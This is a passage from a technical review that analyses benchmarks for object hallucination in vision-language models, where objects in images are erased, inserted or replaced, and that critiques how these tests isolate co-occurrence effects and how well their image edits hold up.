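| Benchmark | Method of removal | LLaVA-1.5 7B, "yes" after removal (%) | LLaVA-1.5 13B, "yes" after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | Inpainting | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| ROHE | Inpainting | at least 60.6 | at least 72.4 |
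| MOH | Patch | 52.2 | 69.5 |
| POPEv2 | Patch | 51.0 | 49.0 |

The ROHE figures are the difference between its two scores, which is the share of pairs with "yes" for both images. The BEAF and ROHE results are within about a point of each other, although two groups made and checked the edits separately. Both groups used the same inpainting program and the same source of photographs, so a weakness in the program or the photographs would affect both results. The rates with patches are mostly lower, perhaps because a black rectangle makes the change obvious. Even so, LLaVA-1.5's answer was "yes" for about half or more of the covered objects.

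LLaVA-1.5's rate of false yeses on POPE's adversarial questions is 12%, far lower than any of these. Those questions ask about absent objects that most often appear with the ones in the picture. The scene left behind when an object is removed is apparently a much stronger cue than this co-occurrence. For example, a tennis player in mid-swing suggests a racket more strongly than the mere presence of a person does, even if people and rackets often appear together.

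Larger models were often no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. In BEAF and ROHE, the 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP did worse than the 7B versions. In POPEv2, Qwen2-VL's false yes rate rose from 6% with 2 billion parameters to 22% with 7 billion and 36% with 72 billion. But LLaVA-1.6 34B did better than its 7B version in ROHE, and the three sizes of InternVL2 were about equal in POPEv2.

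Some of the increase comes from larger models saying "yes" more readily. In BEAF, the 13B models also said "yes" more often about objects that had never been in the photograph. But this readiness doesn't fully explain the increase for Qwen2-VL. Its largest version recognized 95% of visible objects, compared with 88% for the smallest. Under the standard statistical model of yes-or-no detection, if the largest version had only been readier to say "yes", its false yes rate would have been about 12%, up from 6% for the smallest. It was 36%, so the largest version was worse at telling the covered objects from the visible ones.

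Higher image resolution seems to help more reliably than more parameters. LLaVA-1.6 (LLaVA-NeXT) accepts images at higher resolution than LLaVA-1.5. From the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 to that of LLaVA-1.6, the share of ROHE pairs with both answers right rose from 39% to 59%, and the share of correct "no" answers in POPEv2 rose from 49% to 66%. Both research groups draw the same conclusion, though the two generations of LLaVA differ in more than resolution.

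### Asking for a description instead

MOH uses two measures of how often a model reports a covered object. For the polling rate, the model answers a question such as "Is there any visible boat in the image?" For the description rate, the model describes the image in detail, and a program checks whether the description mentions the covered object.

Yang and colleagues had several models from the Qwen-VL and LLaVA families describe each covered image ten times. They kept an image for a model if at least five of that model's descriptions mentioned the missing object. MOH consists of the images that passed this filter for all the models. The description rates are therefore high by design, but the filter did not use the polling question.

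| Model | "Yes" when polled (%) | Mentioned in description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 4.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6 | 47.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 69.5 | 67.9 |

The Qwen models almost always answered correctly when asked directly whether the removed object was there, but they still mentioned it in about half of their descriptions. In POPEv2, the two Qwen2-VL models also answered "yes" for 88% and 96% of visible objects, so the correct answers didn't come from answering "no" every time. The Qwen models seem to detect that the object is not visible but often don't use this information in their descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 failed on both the direct questions and the descriptions, and its 13B version did much worse than its 7B version on the direct questions.

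Yang and colleagues suggest that errors build up over a long description because each word depends on the words before it. That may be so, but the two tasks also differ. A polling question directs the model to one object and, in MOH, stresses that it must be visible, while a description has to make sense of the whole scene. In one image, where a patch hid the dining table, LLaVA-1.5 described children gathered around a dining table as a man prepared to cut a cake. This seems reasonable, since the cake was probably on a table and the patch could easily be hiding it.

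A polling score therefore doesn't predict how often a model will invent objects in a description. BEAF found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. Shikra had by far the highest True Understanding, but 77% of its descriptions of BEAF's images mentioned at least one absent object, compared with 74% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 68% for InstructBLIP 7B. InstructBLIP 13B, however, did worst on both measures. The descriptions are scored on every absent object, not just the removed one, so the two measures would differ somewhat even for a consistent model.

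To see which scenes produce the errors, Yang and colleagues sorted MOH's images into ten settings, including kitchens, bathrooms, offices, streets and ski resorts. Models invented boats more than any other object in waterfront scenes, and trains more than any other object in railroad scenes. They also tended strongly to invent sinks in bathrooms. These results fit a co-occurrence prior, but they would also occur without one. Most photographs of railroads show trains, so covering objects in them will produce many images with a missing train. Dividing the number of invented trains by the number of covered trains would show whether models invent them unusually often.

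ReactBench, by Zhou and colleagues, varies the question in other ways. Its object-erasure task has 1,595 images from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed labels for objects and their relations. In each image, an image-editing model erased one of a pair of objects that often occur together, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and people checked the results. Each image has 12 questions. The models' average accuracy was 62% on yes-or-no questions, 50% on multiple choice and 22% on questions that required a short answer in the model's own words.

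The wording of the question mattered as much as its format. Models answered 58% of plain questions about the missing object correctly. Accuracy rose to 69% when the question began with a general fact, such as that skateboards typically have four wheels. Zhou and colleagues had expected it to fall, and suggest that the reminder makes models more careful. Accuracy was only 32% when the question included an absurd alternative, such as whether there are wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard. The right answer is "neither", but the question implies that one of them is there, and a model that picks the wheels may be choosing the less ridiculous option, so the low score is weak evidence that the model believes it sees wheels.

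### Reasoning before answering

One might hope that a model would catch the error if it first described what it saw and reasoned about it step by step. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running 11 models twice, once answering directly and once with an instruction to examine the image closely and reason before answering. They also tested two models only with reasoning, including the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-32B. Some of the results on the erasure task were:

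| Model | Direct answer (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | not tested | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.6 | 47.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 29.3 | 43.8 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy for six of the 11 models and raised it for five. Average accuracy fell by about half a point, and would have fallen by two points without LLaVA-1.6's large gain. The Thinking model, which is trained to reason, was also less accurate than the Instruct model of the same size answering directly. So reasoning didn't reliably reduce these errors, but the results don't show that it generally increases them. Zhou and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer ones before they reached an answer.

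One example shows how the model's written reasoning can fail. After an edit removed the ball from a boy's baseball glove, the model was asked what was inside the glove. It noted that the boy was playing baseball, then described a ball with red stitching, slightly flattened as if a bat had hit it. The model had used its first observation to support a guess and added matching details without checking the picture.

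Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort such failures by the kind of association behind them. It attributed 35% to the scene, 33% to an activity such as playing baseball, and 27% to a visible object that normally has the missing part. These figures aren't evidence that co-occurrence caused the errors, because the researchers told the language model that the false report came from a co-occurrence prior and asked it only to decide which type. An error caused by a badly erased object or a leading question would have fallen into one of the same categories or the 5% left unclassified.

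The newest models in ReactBench, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, were released in 2026. Both did worse on direct questions than the older Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct. All the models in ReactBench have openly available weights. MissingBench-Verified also includes proprietary models from 2026, but it removes an essential part of an object instead of the whole object. Five of its nine models noticed fewer than half of the missing parts. Luo and colleagues also tested five of the models with an open-ended question that never named the missing part. The ranking of those five stayed the same, although the wording of a question can change how often each model fails.

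All nine models missed the same 73 of the 452 removals. If each model had failed at its own rate but independently of the others, the expected number of shared misses would be at most two. No model's failure rate changed by more than four points across repeated runs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the overlap either. Some missing parts are evidently hard for all nine models to notice, though the human annotators seldom missed one.

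## Inserting or replacing an object to test what it suggests

Erasing an object tests whether the rest of the scene is enough for a model to report it. Adding an object tests how that object affects what the model reports, and this involves three separate questions:

- Does the model miss the added object because it does not belong in the scene? Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, showed GPT-5 an unedited photograph of an office, and it recognized a mouse but missed a train.
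- Does the model report something that usually accompanies the added object? *SpurLens* (2025) gives an example in which a bird feeder led LLaVA to report a bird that was not there.
- If the added object took another's place, does the model stop noticing things that usually go with the object now gone? It might overlook a pair of skis once a bear has replaced the skier.

A co-occurrence prior could cause all three errors, but only the invented companion is an object hallucination. The other two are false "no" answers about objects in the picture. Hallucinations and false "no" answers need separate scores, because a model that often answers "no" will invent few companions but miss many real objects.

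### Pasting an elephant into a living room

Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, had already shown some of these effects. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one MSCOCO photograph and pasted it at many positions in a photograph of a living room. A leading detector missed the elephant at some positions and labeled it a chair at one. The detector also missed a cup and a book that it had found in the unedited living room photograph, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

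A pasted object can cause such errors just by covering things. To check this, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps and compared the detector's boxes with those for the unedited image. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between matching boxes fell below one half. 20.6% of positions were affected. The figure was 6.7% when they left out positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original object, and 4.5% when they kept only those where it covered no part of any original object. Most of the effect therefore came from covering original objects, but some occurred without it.

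The remaining effect may not come from co-occurrence. The detector also made new errors when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same photograph, although the combination of objects was familiar. Some of these errors do seem to come from context, such as when it labeled a cow's foot near a television a "remote". But in another test, a different detector, YOLOv3, labeled a partly hidden cat a zebra. It labeled the cat correctly when the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, but labeled it a dog when they added random noise there. Random noise doesn't usually appear with dogs, so pixels elsewhere in an image can change a label without any learned association between objects.

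### How AutoHallusion chooses an object

*AutoHallusion* automated the choice of objects for testing vision-language models. The program starts with an MSCOCO photograph or an image generated from the tested model's description of a scene. It then prompts the model with text alone to find which objects the model predicts will appear together.

Let d(q, c) be the distance between the statement that object q is present and what the model answers about q when told only that object c is there. A small distance means that c leads the model to expect q. The program has three strategies:

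- **Abnormal insertion:** paste in the object q with the largest sum of d(q, c) over the objects c in the scene, and ask whether q is there.
- **Paired insertion:** find the pair with the smallest single d(q, c), paste in c without q, and ask about q.
- **Correlated removal:** among the objects in the scene, erase the q with the smallest sum of d(q, c), and ask whether it is there.

Suppose the scene is an office. To keep the table short, only the desk and the monitor count towards the sum, and a coffee maker is available for pasting. The distances are invented and run from 0 (certainly there) to 1 (certainly not):

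| Object q | Given a desk | Given a monitor | Sum | Given a coffee maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking pot | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.40 |
| Coffee beans | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.02 |
| Keyboard (in the scene) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Office chair (in the scene) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Abnormal insertion adds the cooking pot, which has the largest sum. Correlated removal erases the chair, which scores slightly higher than the keyboard. Paired insertion adds a coffee maker, and the question is about coffee beans. The beans have a high sum because they are unusual in an office, but paired insertion requires only one strong association, regardless of how well the object suits the rest of the scene.

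To insert an object, the program cuts it out and pastes it onto the image without blending. In the generated scenes, the inserted object covers about 4% of the image. When an object is removed, DALL-E 2 fills the gap. The questions are about whether an object is there, or where one object is in relation to another. Some questions begin with the model's own caption for the image, which can mislead the model further.

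### What the 98% success rates count

The tests covered GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision, Claude 3, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. These are the average success rates at causing an error:

| Strategy | Images | Any question (%) | Questions about presence (%) | Questions about position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal insertion | Generated | 97.2 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
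| Paired insertion | Generated | 99.8 | 97.3 | 85.7 |
| Correlated removal | Generated | 96.2 | 76.4 | 87.8 |
| Abnormal insertion | Photographs | 100.0 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Paired insertion | Photographs | 99.9 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| Correlated removal | Photographs | 96.1 | 80.8 | 90.5 |

The paper's headline figures, 97.7% for generated images and 98.7% for photographs, are the averages of the "any question" rates over the five models and three strategies. Each rate is the share of edited images that count as successes. The program asks several questions about each image, and the image counts as a success if the model answers at least one wrongly or gives contradictory answers to two of them. With GPT-4V and abnormal insertion, for example, 80% of the generated images produced a wrong answer, 92.5% produced a contradiction, and 96% produced at least one of the two.

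A model can therefore fail on nearly every image while answering most questions correctly. On a benchmark that the researchers later assembled from these cases, GPT-4V answered 66% of the questions correctly and Claude 3 answered 37%. These figures are lower than they would be for a random sample of edits, because the benchmark consists of cases that had already caused errors.

*AutoHallusion* concludes that questions about presence cause more errors than questions about position. The table supports this for both kinds of insertion, but for removals, questions about position cause more errors.

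The rates for paired insertion also provide little evidence about how often models invent an object that usually accompanies the pasted one. According to the paper's appendix, the presence questions for this strategy are about the pasted object, such as the coffee maker. Questions about the missing coffee beans belong to a third category, which counts towards the overall rate but has no separate column in the results.

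The best evidence in the paper is a smaller test with GPT-4V. The researchers used the same pasting method for objects that were out of place, chosen at random, or suited to the scene:

| Pasted object | Any failure (%) | Wrong answer about its presence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Out of place | 96.0 | 62.0 |
| Random | 98.5 | 50.5 |
| Suited to the scene | 93.0 | 27.5 |

All three groups had the same crude edges, so poor pasting can't easily explain why GPT-4V was wrong about out-of-place objects more than twice as often as about suitable ones. With 200 images per group, chance can't explain it either. But the 27.5% error rate for suitable objects may understate how often GPT-4V failed to detect them, because it could also have answered "yes" based on the scene. The rate of at least one kind of failure barely changed between groups, so the headline figures would have been almost as high if nothing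 had been out of place.

The error rate also depended on the object's size. When the researchers enlarged an out-of-place object from 100 to 400 pixels on each side, wrong answers about its presence fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a strong expectation causes the most errors when the visual evidence is weak. The result also means that an error rate measured at one size applies only to that size.

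In a further test, the other four models answered questions about images designed around GPT-4V's expectations instead of their own. LLaVA-1.5 gave wrong answers to 70.5% of questions about the presence of out-of-place objects, down from 87.4% on images designed around its own expectations. The error rate also fell for Gemini and MiniGPT-4, but not for Claude 3. This suggests that what a model expects from text alone helps to predict what it will overlook, although GPT-4V's images may also have been easier to interpret. Questions about missing companions, however, caused more errors on GPT-4V's images.

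### Out-of-place objects in newer tests

Unedited photographs provide a check that doesn't depend on pasting in objects. For ORIC, Li and colleagues used 1,000 MSCOCO photographs and 2,000 questions. To find objects that were present but out of place, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph and kept the smaller objects that it labeled unlikely. To find absent objects that would fit the scene, they used CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image.

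GPT-5's published scores imply that it missed about 30% of the out-of-place objects and reported about 14% of the plausible objects that were absent. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, the figures are about 25% and 15%. Poor scene fit does not account for all the misses, because the method deliberately asks about the smaller objects in each photograph, and a train in an office, for example, may well be a toy on a shelf.

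*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* deals with the size problem by painting different objects into the same place. The surroundings helped models identify an object that suited the scene, even when the researchers added noise to the object, but distracted them when the object did not belong.

*DO-Bench* uses 124 generated scenes that each include an out-of-place object and lack a typical one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the out-of-place object 44% of the time, GPT-5.2 81%, Claude Opus 4.6 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 92%. Half of the questions about this object began with a false statement that it was absent, such as "I am certain there is no...", so the misses reflect both poor recognition and deference to the user. The models would probably have found more objects without these statements.

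*SpurLens* also used unedited images to study how seeing one object can lead a model to report a related object that is absent. It searched for the cues that most often led to these false reports, which were much more common in images that contained such a cue. A search for the strongest cues will select some partly by chance, and photographs that contain a cue, such as a bird feeder, also differ from others in other ways. Replacing one object while keeping the rest of the scene fixed avoids the second problem.

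### Replacing a skier with a bear

Xu and colleagues built Causal-HalBench from 757 MSCOCO photographs and 1,387 edited copies. Each copy has one object replaced, and they chose the replacement as follows:

1. Pick an object to replace, such as a person on skis.
2. Pick a contextual object, which stays in the picture. The program draws it at random, favoring objects that often appear with the one being replaced. In the example, the backpack had a 59% chance and the skis 41%, and the program drew the skis.
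3. List the objects that seldom appear with the contextual object, and have Google's Gemini choose one that would suit the space. Gemini chose a bear.
4. Have Gemini rewrite a description of the photograph with a bear instead of a person, and give it to an inpainting program along with a slightly widened mask of the person.
5. Discard poor results by hand.

The test is presented as a causal experiment. Its diagram has four variables: the image X, the question Q, the answer Y and the co-occurrence bias C. Arrows run from X and Q to Y because the answer depends on both. Arrows also run from C to X and Y because the same co-occurrence patterns shape the images and the model's habits of answering. This makes C a confounder, a common cause that can make X and Y appear more closely connected than they are.

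Replacing an object is an intervention, written do(X = x_cf). The experimenter now decides what goes with the skis, which removes the arrow from C to X. Xu and colleagues define the average causal effect as

ACE = E[Y | do(X = X_cf), Q] − E[Y | X, Q],

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that each term is simply an accuracy. The intervention leaves the arrow from C to Y in place, since the model keeps all its expectations. The formula therefore gives the effect of exchanging one image for another. Attributing that effect to co-occurrence requires the further assumption that the exchange changed nothing else that matters.

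Xu and colleagues turn this into three measures:

- Contextual object Accuracy Change (CAC) = accuracy on contextual objects before the replacement − accuracy after it. A high value means that the model loses sight of the skis once the skier has gone.
- Absent object Accuracy Change (AAC) = accuracy on absent objects after the replacement − accuracy before it. These are objects that usually accompany the one replaced, such as a snowboard. A high value means that the model stops reporting a snowboard once the person has gone.
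- Counterfactual object Hallucination Rate (CHR) = 1 − accuracy on inserted objects. This is the share of bears and other newcomers that the model misses. Despite its name, it does not count object hallucinations as this article defines them.

There are 1,387 questions about contextual objects and 2,774 about absent objects for each version of the images, plus 1,387 about inserted objects. The first four columns of results below give the share of "yes" answers:

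| Model | Contextual, before (%) | Contextual, after (%) | Absent, before (%) | Absent, after (%) | Inserted objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8 | 79.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 | 85.6 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 | 86.1 | 27.6 | 20.5 | 29.3 |
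| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8 | 77.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 | 68.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 75.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 73.8 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 21.4 |

Kimi-VL had the largest change on absent objects. Its false yeses fell from 24.8% to 14.6%, a 10.2-point gain in accuracy as measured by AAC. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest loss on contextual objects, at 8.1 points.

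Sampling error is too small to explain Gemini's loss or Kimi-VL's gain. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). Doubling it gives a margin of about 3 points for Gemini and 2 points for Kimi-VL. On absent objects, though, accuracy changed by 1.5 points or less for six of the nine models, which is close to or within the margin. These margins are rough because asking the same question before and after an edit makes the comparison more precise, while taking many of the edited images from the same photograph makes it less precise.

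The published totals also call for some caution. When each part of the results is weighted by its number of questions, GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 87.0% instead of the published 84.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is 83.5% instead of 86.1%. GPT-4o then ranks above Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of below it.

### Two changes at once

Replacing the skier with a bear removes one cue and adds another. If a model then overlooks the skis, it may be because no person is there to suggest them or because the bear makes them unlikely. The bear's influence is especially strong because the method uses replacements that seldom appear with the contextual object. A third version of the photograph, with the skier erased and nothing added, would help to separate the two effects. Removal tests such as BEAF make that kind of edit.

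Both accuracy changes also increase if a model becomes less likely to answer "yes" about edited images in general. It would then miss more skis and falsely report fewer snowboards, and both would count as evidence of co-occurrence. All nine models did answer "yes" less often to both kinds of question after the edits. Under the standard statistical model of yes-or-no detection, a general shift away from "yes" large enough to explain Kimi-VL's loss on contextual objects would also have lowered its rate of false "yes" answers from 24.8% to about 17%. The rate actually fell to 14.6%, so only a small part of the 10.2-point gain is clearly specific to the absent objects.

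By the same calculation, however, Gemini's false yeses should have fallen from 12.6% to about 8%. They barely changed, so general reluctance to answer yes can't account for its 8.1-point loss on contextual objects. Damage from the inpainting could account for some of it, because skis touch the skier and a widened mask may cover part of them. But the other models saw the same images and lost only 1.8 to 5.4 points, so damage would explain Gemini's larger loss only if Gemini were unusually sensitive to it. Gemini's role in choosing the replacements may also have contributed, since models in AutoHallusion's tests tended to do worse on images designed around their own expectations.

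Xu and colleagues checked the edits by hand and with CLIP. On average, the edited region's CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 22.4 for the name of the original object and rose from 20.6 to 27.5 for the name of the new one. This confirms that the bears generally look like bears, but it gives no information about the skis.

LLaVA-OneVision mentioned an absent object in 27% of its brief descriptions of the edited images, compared with 19% across all images, which implies a rate of only about 5% on the originals. The other six models in this comparison also did worse on the edited images. Xu and colleagues take this as more evidence of co-occurrence, but polling showed the opposite change, with fewer false reports after the edits. The two tests may differ because descriptions are open to errors that the polling questions don't cover. A model may call the inserted animal by the wrong name, or the inpainting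 program may have painted something that isn't on the list of labels.

### Are newer models more susceptible?

Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to these errors, which they attribute to larger amounts of training data. In their example, Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, while the older LLaVA-NeXT missed 6.8%. The margins of error are about two points and one point, respectively, much smaller than the difference between the models.

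But Qwen2.5-VL also missed 30.0% of the contextual objects in the unedited photographs, and LLaVA-NeXT missed 9.1%. Each model therefore missed inserted objects between two and three percentage points less often than contextual ones. The comparison is imperfect because inserted objects may be larger or more prominent, but it gives no sign that Qwen2.5-VL has special difficulty with objects that don't belong.

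The simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5-VL tends to answer "no". Of the nine models, it had the fewest false yeses and the most misses on contextual objects. In *DO-Bench*, it answered "yes" to 28% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for 60% of them. The misleading statements in that test encouraged some of the "no" answers, but GPT-5.2 received such statements too and answered "yes" 55% of the time.

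InternVL2.5 is a better example of a model that has trouble recognizing out-of-place objects. It missed 29.3% of the inserted objects but only 11.1% of the contextual objects in the original images. It was not reluctant to say "yes", since it often did so for objects that weren't there.

The results also don't follow the models' ages. Kimi-VL, whose technical report appeared two months after Qwen2.5-VL's, missed only 7.4% of the inserted objects. Comparing generations from one developer is fairer because it avoids some of the differences between companies, but those results are mixed too. In *DO-Bench*, accuracy rose from 40% for Qwen-VL-7B to 66% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Zhou and colleagues' erasure task, InternVL3-8B did 13 points better than InternVL2.5-8B, but Qwen3.5-9B did about 4 points worse than the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

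### Marking the object instead of saying "yes"

A "yes" doesn't show where a model locates the object. Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, tested models that mark an object's pixels. Their benchmark, HalluSegBench, has 3,673 pairs of images. Each pair has an original and a copy in which an image generator replaced one object with a similar one, such as an elephant with a giraffe or a bowl with a teapot. When asked for the elephant, a model should mark it in the original and mark nothing in the edited copy.

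Their main measure, the Confusion Mask Score, is

CMS = (α|C| + |N|) / (α|M|),

where M is the region of the similar object that is actually there, C is the part of M that the model wrongly marks, and N is whatever it marks elsewhere. The researchers set α to 3, so marking the lookalike counts three times as much as marking the background. Suppose the giraffe covers 1,000 pixels, and a model asked for an elephant marks 800 of these and 150 others. Its score is (3 × 800 + 150)/(3 × 1,000), or 0.85. A model that marks nothing scores 0.

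The main result is that models handled the two kinds of mismatch between word and image differently. The average score was 0.40 when the researchers asked for a giraffe in the original photograph of an elephant, and 0.62 when they asked for an elephant in the edited picture of a giraffe. Li and colleagues conclude that errors driven by vision are more common than errors driven by the wording, and that models rely on context instead of visual evidence.

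The difference in scores is clear, but it has several possible causes. One is a co-occurrence prior, since the original object may suit its surroundings better than the replacement. The edited object may also keep some of the original's outline or position, and the request may still contain a phrase such as "on the left" that fits the picture. The score rises mainly when a model marks the lookalike itself. A model that takes a teapot for a bowl is confusing similar objects, and it could make that mistake against a blank background.

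Some of the models had also learned from data in which the requested object was nearly always present, like the early models that answered "yes" to every polling question. SESAME, whose training included requests for absent objects, scored 0.43 on edited images with ordinary descriptions of the object, while LISA-7B scored 0.73. Li and colleagues trained their own model, RobustSeg, on pairs like those in the benchmark. It scored 0.40 on the same edited images, only slightly better than SESAME, but cut the score on the original photographs from 0.20 to 0.11. Training on edited pairs therefore helped much more with wrong descriptions than with edited images.

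## Whether an edit isolates the effect of co-occurrence

If a model still reports a sink after someone erases it from a photograph of a kitchen, it takes more to conclude that the model did so because kitchens usually have sinks. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The object and all its traces are gone.
2. The edit changed nothing else that matters.
3. The model saw the object in the original photograph.
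4. The "yes" is more than a general tendency to say "yes".
5. The error becomes more common as the co-occurrence gets stronger.

The published tests support the first and fourth premises fairly well, but they have hardly examined the fifth.

### Traces of the object

For BEAF, Moon and colleagues cropped the area where each object had been and used CLIP to score how well it matched the object's name. The average score fell from 53.7 before the removal to 47.9 after. It is hard to tell whether this drop is large enough, because they give no score for areas that never contained the object. If such areas average 47, the objects are gone, but if they average 35, much of the match remains. Causal-HalBench does provide a baseline, the score for the name of an object that was never there. Relative to that baseline, the edits removed about 70% of the original object's match.

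CLIP's score is also a questionable measure of whether an object is gone, because the rest of the scene may influence it. *Supplementary Material for "BEAF"* shows the removals with the least favorable changes in score, most of them removals of people. The score rose in these cases, in one from 22.8 to 40.1, although a separate object detector found the person in the original and nobody in the edited copy. Many vision-language models use CLIP's vision encoder, so a high score after a removal may reflect the same error that BEAF is meant to detect, rather than a bad edit.

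The detector, Faster R-CNN, no longer found 96% of the removed objects. The other 4% amount to about 70 of the 1,727 edited images. Even if leftover traces led LLaVA-1.5 13B to answer "yes" for all 70, those answers would account for only four percentage points of its 72.2% false yes rate. But a detector is built to find whole objects, so it won't flag a leftover shadow. BEAF relied on people to catch such traces, and they found the shadow of an erased motorcycle, the outline of an erased person's arm, and a table that was still recognizable after editing.

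MERLIM has far more edited images and relied on automatic checks. Villa and colleagues kept an edit only if the features of the whole image stayed similar and no box drawn by a detector had an overlap above 0.7 with the erased object's box (the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together). The overlap check can miss a partial removal. If the lower 60% of a person remains and the detector boxes that part, the overlap is about 0.6 and the image passes.

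The detector results are worse for PURGE, a framework for testing and retraining models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports running a detector on samples of 5,000 edited images. The detector found no sign of the object in 93% of the images in one set, PURGE-D, but in only 80% of those in another, PURGE-H, where a program had filled the gap left by the object. PURGE's developers also inspected a tenth of their data by hand and passed every image they checked. The two checks can't both be right about PURGE-H. The detector may have reported objects because the scene suggested them, or the developers may have been lenient because they knew what each image was meant to show.

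The original model answered "yes" for 64.8% of the removed objects in PURGE-H's test images. Suppose the test images were like the sample, and the object was still visible in all of the 20% that the detector flagged. Even if the model answered "yes" for every one of those, it would also have answered "yes" for about 45 of the remaining 80 in every hundred, or 56%. Incomplete removal therefore couldn't explain most of the errors.

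Blind questioning is a better check than inspection. Luo and colleagues asked annotators the same kind of question as the models, and the annotators' 98% accuracy is direct evidence that a person could see what was missing.

Covering the object with an opaque patch leaves none of its pixels visible, but the patch gives clues about the object. A patch cut to the object's shape shows its outline. A rectangle reveals less, although its size and position still narrow down what could be behind it. Inpainting removes the outline if it works well, but it may add something new to the filled area.

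### What else the edit changed

*Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) shows that inpainting programs often follow the shape of the mask and paint the original object or a new one into it. Wasserman, Rotstein and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Paint by Inpaint* when they made about a million removal pairs to train an image editor. If the mask missed part of an object, the program could paint the object again.

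To fix this, they widened each mask, asked the program for an empty background, and made three versions of every fill. If the three differed a lot, they assumed the program had painted objects, since plain background tends to come out much the same each time. But three fills that all contained a sink would be similar too, so they also rejected fills that matched the erased object's name too well.

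*ERASCORE* (2026), a method for scoring removals, finds that even strong recent programs still add plausible invented content. Quality measures that compare small patches struggle to detect it, presumably because every patch of a well-painted invented sink looks natural. *ERASCORE* first proposes regions that might be objects and then examines each one. With this step, its test for invented content ranks a random invented fill as worse than a random clean one 86% of the time, compared with 48%, no better than chance, without it.

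This threatens the fifth premise as well as the first two. An inpainting program is more likely to paint a sink into a kitchen than a surfboard. If it sometimes painted back a sink it was meant to remove, reports of "erased" objects would rise with co-occurrence even if the model described every image correctly. BEAF is less exposed to this problem than most tests because people checked its images.

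Villa and colleagues checked whether the edits in MERLIM had added objects by running another detector, Mask R-CNN, on the images before and after editing. Of about 447,000 boxes it drew on the edited images, only 3,290, or 0.7%, had no counterpart in the original. They conclude that the edits don't explain the models' errors. But most of the boxes belong to objects that the edits never touched, so the percentage was bound to be low. There was about one unmatched box for every ten of the 31,373 edited images. Many of the unmatched boxes may be harmless, such as one around a chair whose hidden half the program had to invent. The check also can't detect an object that the program painted back in, because its box would match the one in the original.

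PURGE-D filters inpainted edits for visible seams by measuring how much the colors change in a narrow ring around the mask and discarding the image if the average change is above 45. On the usual color scale of 0 to 255, this removes only fairly obvious seams, and it does not catch a smoothly painted sink. PURGE-D also limits the size of the erased object and excludes objects that noticeably overlap others, as well as photographs with more than ten labeled objects. These rules make the edits cleaner, but they also exclude riders on horses and crowded kitchen counters, where the surroundings may suggest the missing object most strongly.

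Even a natural-looking fill can change what a model writes. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) damaged the center of 4,000 photographs, had versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion restore it, and compared captions of the original and restored images. In one example, "a man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt". When the second version of Stable Diffusion filled a blanked-out center, the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's captions and human-written ones fell by about 3%. With the third version, which restored the blanked areas much less accurately, it fell by 30%.

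These losses don't carry over directly to removal tests. The program had to restore the original content, with the original caption as a guide, and some of the loss comes from details it couldn't have known. Captions also degraded less when the researchers blurred the center instead of blanking it out, because a blur leaves hints of the original content, which would be traces of the removed object in a removal test.

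Yashwante and colleagues examined a separate vision encoder and found that its attention shifted most within the restored area and much less outside it. Erasing a plant may therefore have little effect on the model's answer to a question about the other end of the desk. But a question about the plant itself directs the model to the restored area, where the restoration has the most effect.

### Whether the model saw the object

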